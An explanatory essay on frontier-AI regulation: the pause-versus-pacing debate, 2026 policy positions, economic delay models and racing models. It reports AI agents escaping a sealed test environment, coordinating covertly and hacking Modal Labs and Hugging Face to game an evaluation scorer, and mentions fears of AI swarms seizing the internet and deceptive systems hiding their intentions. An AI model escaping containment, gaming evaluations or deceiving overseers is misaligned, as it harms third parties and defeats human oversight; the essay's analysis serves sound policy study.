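# Collaborative and restrictive approaches to regulating frontier AI

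## What the dispute is about and who takes which side

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with them. The models write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. The same abilities can help someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and many researchers fear that people could lose control of more capable systems. Governments are trying to regulate these models before they have the staff, information and legal powers to do it well. The dispute is over what governments should do until they have them.

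Part of the difficulty is that AI advances faster than governments act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei likened political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a day to greet another tree. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic and so is not neutral, but Washington's record supports his point. President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI oversight, and took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). Statutes take even longer, and in September Zachary Basu (2026) judged in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement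 on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable that year and probably until early 2029, whichever party controlled Congress.

The rest of the difficulty is that developers hold most of the relevant knowledge. Even David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and opposes new licensing rules, conceded this to the companies in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprinted: "I don't see what you see in the lab." Developers' knowledge is also incomplete. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman complained that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that each company sets its own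 danger thresholds, grades its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes.

People draw opposite conclusions from this ignorance. House Speaker Mike Johnson told NBC that he would recall the House to vote on AI "if we had the solution", and warned Congress against rushing into rules it does not yet understand. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, argued that the public and policymakers cannot democratically decide the pace of AI without the necessary information, so the law should start by making developers disclose it.

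### The terms

Regulatory capacity is the staff, money, technical knowledge, access and legal powers that a regulator needs to judge and act. A collaborative approach relies on developers to supply much of this capacity by sharing information, access and expertise with the government while development continues. A restrictive approach forbids, delays or caps training or release unless the developer meets set conditions. One law can do both, for example by having an agency test models together with their makers and allowing it to block the models that fail.

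A pause stops the training of more capable models, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Existing models stay in use. Rodriguez stresses that businesses and scientists could keep finding new uses for them during a pause, because many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine ChatGPT being shut down.

Pacing slows the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The distinction is less sharp than he suggests. A rule might require a company to show that it can control its current model before it trains a stronger one. This would barely delay a company that could show it at once, but a company that needed two years would have to pause training stronger models for that long.

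### From the pause letter to the September essay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, urged every AI laboratory to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, at once and for no less than half a year. The signatories wanted the pause to be used to develop shared safety protocols and independent oversight. They also wanted new regulatory authorities, tracking of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. Wired's report on the letter, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, describes worries about an "out-of-control race" between developers, lost jobs, misinformation and more distant dangers. The Guardian (2023) reported that six months later the letter had more than 30,000 signatures but no pause had followed. Max Tegmark, the Institute's co-founder, said he had never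 expected the companies to stop, and blamed a "race to the bottom".

Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because he doubts that anyone could have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, so researchers trying to fix their alignment (whether a system reliably pursues what its makers intend) would have been like psychologists experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair reply to the letter's call for safety research but not to its call for regulation, since nobody needs a deceptive model to study before setting up a regulator or writing a liability rule.

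Then, in July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave the White House voluntary commitments to test their models before release. Developers later published safety frameworks, their own policies tying levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic, for instance, sorts its models into safety levels based on those used in biology laboratories. Competition can weaken these policies. Rodriguez cites the 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework, in which the company said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without them.

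The argument changed after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that some of its agents had escaped from a sealed test environment onto the internet. The agents broke into the systems of at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the attack as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had traded messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

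Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei concedes. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, prompted by a rival's failure, though he adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI interrupted its training, and Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself.

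A week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan among them. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Its argument runs in four steps:

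- The leading companies believe that they could be close to automating AI research.
- Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.
- Society may therefore need the option to buy time, but every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.
- The tools for slowing everyone together do not exist, so the US government should support an international effort to develop them.

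The letter does not ask for a slowdown now, but readers missed this at once. In August, when the letter had 1,376 signatures, an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) said the signatories wanted to slow development until humans could make sure that they control the models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the narrow wording made so many signatures possible because people could sign even if they agreed only on the need to prepare. The signatories' comments support him. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

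The letter is also weaker evidence of what the workforce believes than of what its leaders believe. By one count on the day of publication, using headcounts from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The organisers seem to have focused on senior people, so these low percentages are little evidence of what other employees believe.

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter by calling for an immediate slowdown. His reasons were the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He wrote that self-improvement had drastically sped up AI progress since roughly the summer. He proposed that companies first take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common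 safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified. He believed that if these steps delayed critical levels of capability by a year or two, alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

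Altman agreed with him, but Trump did not. By Monday 14 September, Trump had pushed back against AI safety rules three times in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). The headline paraphrases his post that day. He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China, and claimed that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. CBS News could not establish which rules he meant (*Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

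Still, his boast had some basis. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials had found similar capabilities in it. Although the administration refused to slow AI down, it had already held back three models, case by case and without a general rule.

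### Two questions under one name

Arguments about "slowing AI" usually mix two questions. The first is how fast capabilities should grow. The second is whether the state should work with AI companies, police them or keep its distance, and an answer to the first does not settle it.

Amodei supports both a slowdown and close cooperation. Trump wants speed, but he also cooperates with the industry, on lighter terms. At the end of September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Sacks wants the government to keep its distance but does not object to a slowdown that the companies choose for themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026) want safety talks but distrust the terms on which the industry offers them. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,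 they call the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, "a ruse", and propose their own structure for the talks.

The clearest example dates from 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders published essays within hours of each other. Newspapers had been grouping the two companies together as supporters of a slowdown. Both want limits on the most capable systems and want developers to show adequate safeguards before they go further. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies the central difference as who decides. Altman and Brockman propose that the laboratories agree on shared standards, without giving governments a specific role, whereas Amodei had outlined principles for a law.

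Separating the questions also clarifies which one each standard objection addresses. If a slowdown in America would hand the lead to China, that is a reason not to slow down, but it is not a reason to keep inspectors out. Regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, is a risk whenever regulators and companies work closely together, however fast development goes. Vice President JD Vance had capture or something near it in mind when he said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". His remark is a reason not to let those companies write the rules, but it doesn't address whether development is going too fast, and he acknowledged at the same time that AI has risks.

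### Four positions

Basu summarizes Trump's doctrine as building faster, regulating less and beating China. Trump says "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most developers train on, told Congress in December that "America must win the global AI competition" for the sake of security, prosperity and democratic values, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026).

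Sacks argues for letting the companies police themselves. He says OpenAI and Anthropic hold a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He thinks self-interest gives them reason to, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous product-liability claims and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He objects that suspending antitrust law would let the two form a cartel, and that an approval process would displace liability. He also does not trust METR as a referee, since he considers it intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. If the companies refuse to slow down until they get their preferred rules, he concludes, the public will know that they were after regulatory capture. The staff letter's signatories had already made the counterargument that no company can risk slowing down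 first. Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta, also described restraint as the company's own affair. In a post carried in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he wrote that alignment "can be the gating factor for scaling" as Meta nears the frontier.

Supporters of cooperation and pacing accept much of the case for building. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe safe AI was impossible. Altman says much the same with more visible reluctance. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that he loves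 "technological acceleration", "but I love people more". In Congress, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar have pursued a narrower cooperative plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, but would not require them to slow development. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which he means as a practical merit but critics can cite as evidence of a commercial motive.

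Supporters of a pause think oversight should be in place before stronger models are developed, as the 2023 letter argued. The best-known politicians who take this position are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to pause advanced AI development, ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Mowshowitz holds a milder version. He would require each laboratory to meet testing and safety requirements, and any that failed would have to pause its frontier training until it could meet them, while the others continued.

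The last group would prohibit the most dangerous development until someone has shown that it is safe, whereas the 2023 pause could have ended after a set time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, explained the reasoning in his clause-by-clause criticism of the staff letter. He says experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about it. He sees little use in the security measures and stronger oversight that the signatories want time for, because he thinks no human precaution will hold once recursive self-improvement starts in earnest. He would deal with that danger "by just not going there". The probabilities are his own description of expert opinion, and someone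 who puts the risk far lower has no reason to accept the comparison with the bridge.

The four positions do not follow party lines. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Sanders were due to attend the same Washington assembly on AI in September. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government can catch up. Data centres mattered a great deal to many voters in the November elections, and by early December members of Congress and of many state legislatures were drafting rules for AI. The Los Angeles Times found that technology executives still insisted on the freedom to shape AI themselves.

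## What a slowdown gains and what delay costs

Delay makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety work. Amodei therefore asks of any proposal to slow down, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks the 2023 pause letter lacked a good answer. He now sees plenty to do, because he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

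He hopes the slowdown will add a year or two. In June, Amodei wrote that if capabilities kept growing with computing power for only another year or two, the likely result would be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If that forecast is right, the slowdown would roughly double the time left to prepare.

### What people could do with the time

Amodei wants the extra time for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), more testing, and "operational excellence", which mostly means making fewer mistakes, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Interpretability is the clearest example of why he wants it. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared the field's goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track, but that AI as a whole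 was further ahead and advancing very quickly. If he was right, slower growth in capabilities would help even without faster interpretability research, because researchers would have less new behaviour to explain.

Other work may take longer than the time he asks for. *We're Not Ready*, a post on pausing and responsible scaling, estimates that adequate information security could take years to build. Security matters because a thief who copies a model also escapes the rules its developer follows. The post gives no date for the necessary breakthroughs in alignment and says that even decades might not be enough.

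Legislation is slow too. If Zachary Basu is right that Congress will probably not agree on AI regulation before early 2029, a two-year slowdown that began in December 2026 would end before regulators had a statute to enforce. Regulators could still use the slowdown to hire staff and learn how the laboratories work. Amodei adds that society must have a say in how people use AI and needs time to deliberate. However, public debate will hardly affect developers until some institution can act on it.

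The evidence on how much safer a one-year slowdown would make AI is indirect. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack five weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, so investigators can need weeks to understand a single incident. Developers then need more time to change how they train their models. This supports Amodei's claim that there is useful work to do, but it doesn't measure how much that work would reduce the risk. His statement that a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk is an expert's judgement.

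The benefit of a pause also depends heavily on who works on safety. A fixed-length pause will do little for safety if a company keeps its best researchers preparing the next model. If the company may resume only after showing adequate safeguards, it has a commercial reason to move those researchers to safety work.

Some of Amodei's critics want far more time than he does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than America's lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,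 objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems.

### What waiting costs

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year.

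A number like this is a loose upper limit on the deaths that a year's delay would cause, though opponents of delay sometimes treat it as the actual toll. Most of these people would die even if developers went ahead, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world, as Bostrom himself points out. Medical researchers could also keep using existing models during a slowdown, so they would lose only the discoveries that require stronger models.

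The economic cost of delay is easier to estimate if one assumes a growth rate. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes that AI could raise growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year. If a slowdown postponed this acceleration by one year, consumption in every later year would be about 7% lower than without the delay, which is a large loss but less than one year's growth at the new rate.

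Two other costs depend on how the slowdown works. A country that slows down alone may lose its lead to rivals. And if companies keep buying chips while they are barred from training on them, they can make a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the restriction ends.

### When delay pays

A simple model, which is illustrative and has no measured inputs, shows how these gains and costs trade off. Suppose that if developers went ahead today, the probability of a catastrophe would be p0, and that safety work lowers it by a constant proportion each year. After a delay of d years the probability is

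p = p0·e^(−kd)

where k is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. Meanwhile the value of the future shrinks at a rate of c a year, because people die waiting, benefits arrive later and other disasters may happen first. The expected value of going ahead after d years is then proportional to (1 − p)·e^(−cd).

Waiting a little longer raises the chance of success at a proportional rate of k·p/(1 − p) a year and costs c. So delay pays for as long as

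k·p/(1 − p) > c

and developers should go ahead once the risk has fallen to c/(c + k).

If the initial risk is 10%, k is 0.3 (safety work removes about a quarter of the remaining risk each year) and c is 1%, the best delay is about 3.8 years, which reduces the risk to 3.2%. One year of delay achieves about half of the possible gain, and two years achieve more than four fifths. On these numbers, Amodei's request for a year or two is sensible.

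Other numbers give very different answers. The table shows the best delay in years for the same initial risk of 10%.

| Speed of safety work (k) | c = 0.1% | c = 1% | c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

If k is 0.3 and c is 5%, or if k is 0.05 and c is 1%, developers should not wait at all. People who agree that AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe can therefore disagree completely about slowing down, without either side making a mistake, because they assume different values for k and c.

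Whether slow progress is a reason to wait also depends on the initial risk. With k at 0.05 and c at 1%, an initial risk of 10% makes it better not to wait, because waiting achieves too little. If the initial risk is 50%, the best delay is 22 years. This is roughly how Lifland can be more pessimistic than Amodei about the pace of alignment research and still want a longer slowdown.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that people who oppose restraint because they find the danger far-fetched should ask whether they would support a slowdown if they changed their minds about the danger. If so, they disagree only about p0; otherwise, they must be objecting to something else, such as the cost of a slowdown or its chance of working.

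The choice of c is partly a moral one. Somebody who counts only people alive today will set it high, because many of them will die while they wait. If future generations count equally, c will be close to zero, since a few years hardly matter to a future that might last for millennia, and even small reductions in risk will be worth waiting for. Binder (2021) presented an earlier model of the same kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

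The simple model treats catastrophe as all or nothing and assumes that someone can choose the date. It also assumes that k stays the same for the whole delay, which Bostrom and Nora Belrose both dispute, for different reasons.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He says his risk figures "are completely made up" and serve only to illustrate the trade-off.

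Society chooses how many years to run the AI. As people grow richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra income. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as this ratio, multiplied by the annual risk, stays below the growth rate. With 10% annual growth and a 1% risk, people should stop when the ratio reaches ten. With a 2% risk, they should stop at five, which Americans have already passed, so they should never start.

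How soon the multiple gets from six to ten depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already well off, which economists measure with a parameter called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, extra income loses value slowly, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. Jones himself called this willingness to gamble surprising in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. When γ is 2, extra income loses value faster, and people should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total extinction risk of 4%.

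His second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk when AI is adopted, and lets AI lengthen lives. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. In the columns with longer lives, AI halves the death rate and raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
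| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much better off money can make anyone. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life, so a lower risk of ordinary death can directly offset a higher risk of extinction. The economic case for hurrying is therefore weaker than the medical case, at least for people with preferences like those most economists assume.

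Jones acknowledges that he left delay out of his calculations, and adds that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk and to apply his cutoffs only afterwards. So a cutoff of 4.9% does not mean that society should accept a 4.9% risk today if two years of work would bring it below 3%. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would choose lower cutoffs.

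### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then pausing

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, models delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves those of future generations for later work.

Without superintelligence, these people have an average of 40 years left to live. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch immediately or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

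His basic timing model has almost the same form as the simple one above, with a c of about 2.5%, because one person in 40 dies each year. For a risk of 10% and a k of 0.3, his formula gives a delay of about one year, compared with 3.8 years when c was 1%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also includes tables for many other cases. At an initial risk of 20%, the best delay is 2.6 years if safety work halves the risk every year, eight months if it removes a tenth of the risk every year, and zero if it removes a hundredth. At an initial risk of 50%, the delays are 3.9 years, 9.4 years and zero. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is neither very fast nor very slow.

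Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work proceeds at a constant speed. He expects the fastest progress just after developers build AGI (artificial general intelligence) but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then experiment on the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. In this scenario, the best pause for a person who faces a 5% risk is 3.6 months, and for one who faces a 20% or 50% risk it is 1.3 years.

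These pauses are exactly as long as the phases that Bostrom assumed, the first of which lasts 3.6 months and the second of which ends after 1.3 years. The calculation therefore mostly shows that people should stop waiting when safety work slows down, which is sensible, but nobody knows when that will happen.

The same assumption leads Bostrom to his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI would normally take another five years to build, and the risk starts at 20%, one of his scenarios favours building it immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years, which means launching 3.7 years early. Amodei wants to slow down before AGI arrives. Bostrom thinks the best period for safety research begins after that, while Amodei thinks current models already offer more than researchers have had time to study. Recursive self-improvement strengthens Amodei's case, because developers might have only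 a short time between building a system that can improve itself and losing control of it.

Bostrom also considers the case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is but tests can provide some evidence. A rule that allows a launch after good results and requires more work after bad ones is then better than a fixed waiting time. In one of his scenarios, testing doubles the average wait to three years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In others, testing allows an earlier launch. He adds that tests have value only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

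In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom argues that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI may kill him before he turns 65. A more basic objection is that the paper leaves out people not yet born. Bostrom showed in 2003 that when future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

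He does not present his results as a policy. They assume that someone can set the date at will, and he lists 14 ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, a pause might come so early that people conclude it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. It might exempt the military and so move development there. Officials might also keep extending a brief moratorium until it became permanent.

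### Would safety research stall?

The best-known argument that a pause would backfire is Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She doubts that governments could ever establish a global pause that achieved its purpose. Even if they could, she thinks it would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. If a pause were not global, she predicts that illegal laboratories would appear inside the participating countries and train their models remotely on hardware in countries that had stayed out. These laboratories would presumably care less about safety.

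In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* she also predicts another "winter" for alignment research, in which progress stalls and plausible but false theories become orthodoxy because researchers have no new evidence to refute them. She thinks the field has already spread misleading ideas, such as the expectation that AI systems would rigidly maximise a fixed goal. In terms of the simple model, she expects k to fall towards zero once training stops.

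Belrose and Amodei both hold that safety researchers need capable models to study, and both saw this as a reason against a pause in 2023. It is a much weaker reason against a pause now, because researchers would still have the models of 2026, including agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. It is weaker still against pacing, under which new models keep arriving. But Belrose's argument still applies to dangers that appear only in stronger systems, and researchers would learn less and less from the old models as a pause went on. This problem is greater for Lifland's slowdown of many years than for Amodei's of one or two.

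### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused chips, money or methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose the compute available for training would have grown fivefold a year, and companies keep buying chips at the same rate during a six-month pause. When the pause ends, they can train with √5, or about 2.2, times as much compute as before. If their methods also become three times as efficient each year, the combined increase is about 3.9-fold. After a two-year pause, chips alone would allow a 25-fold increase.

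Without the pause, however, developers would have had the same 2.2 times as much compute on the same date, so the overhang only returns them to the old trend. It can still cancel much of what the pause gained. The dangerous model may arrive hardly later than it would have anyway, and society faces in one step the advances that would otherwise have come in several. Researchers will have spent the six months studying the old models instead of intermediate ones. Governments could avoid part of this by letting developers increase their training compute only gradually after a pause.

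Supporters of a pause reply that investment would also fall, because companies would buy fewer chips if they were not allowed to train on them. If their stock only doubled each year, the jump after a six-month pause would be 1.4-fold. This argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones, because companies order chips and build data centres well in advance. They would also still need hardware during a pause to run existing models for customers, and could switch many of those chips to training when it ended. Limits on chip production would address the stockpile more directly.

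History offers little guidance on whether AI would catch up suddenly after a pause. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, imagined a worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities during which hardware kept improving. He looked for comparable cases in other technologies and found none, which is some evidence that sudden catch-up growth is rare. But a reader of the piece on the AI Impacts blog suggested that most technologies advance only as fast as research on the technology itself, so nothing builds up during a halt. AI progress might instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper. If so, other technologies are poor tests of what would happen with AI.

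The hardware shortage has produced a similar disagreement. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* treats the shortage as strong evidence that a pause would not remove nearly all the obstacles to superintelligence at once. A commenter on the post drew the opposite conclusion, since developers who are short of chips would make good use of any that piled up during a pause. He estimated that if Nvidia released three new generations of graphics cards during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, a given sum would buy 64 times as much compute. That estimate is too high, because the two cards he compared came out about two years apart, and at that rate a given sum would buy only about eight times as much after three years.

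Overhang makes long pauses harder to end. Matthew Barnett warns in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the longer a pause lasts, the more capabilities could jump when governments lift it, which gives them a reason to extend it again. He also doubts that developers could meet a strict requirement to prove their systems safe, because a deceptive AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. He thinks such proof might be decades or even centuries away without a breakthrough in interpretability.

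## Why developers hesitate to slow down alone

Everyone benefits from the extra safety of a slowdown, but a company that slows down alone takes all the competitive losses. Rodriguez writes that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. The public gains little safety, because the rivals are still training their models.

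Developers' reluctance to slow down alone is usually called a prisoner's dilemma. If one of two companies expects the other to slow down, it can win the market by racing. If it expects the other to race, it has to race too or fall behind. So both race, even though both would rather slow down together.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even if it were certain that its rival would stop, but Hassabis and Amodei say they would stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that companies will want to stop if their rivals do, once the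 danger is high enough compared with the profit from going further. Each company then needs to be sure that the others will stop too.

### How competition erodes precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

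A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where teams do not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now wins with a more dangerous AI, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

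s = µ/(e·n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. As long as it is below 1, twice as many teams means half the precautions, and so does twice the enmity.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated with their formulas, in a race with µ = 2, where differences in skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
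|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build AI and finds that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to skip safety precautions to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to skip them too to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so the leader can be careful only if its lead is large relative to that enmity.

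These patterns have exceptions. If skill matters a lot (µ = 4, with e = 0.5) and teams know only their own capability, the risk is slightly lower with five teams than with two (4.0% against 4.7%), because the best of five is probably strong enough not to need shortcuts. If skill matters less and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

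*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily, which fits one part of the model. Players also based their choices on what their opponent had just done. An idealised game is weak evidence of how companies behave, but the second finding matters because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, without seeing what the others chose, and so cannot react to each other.

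### Two companies that can check on each other

Real companies can watch their rivals and react. Suppose two of them have agreed to pace themselves. A company that secretly races gains g over one that keeps its word. The other company, or an inspector, catches it with probability q, and being caught costs it F, because its rival starts racing again, customers leave or a government fines it. The agreement holds when

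q·F ≥ g

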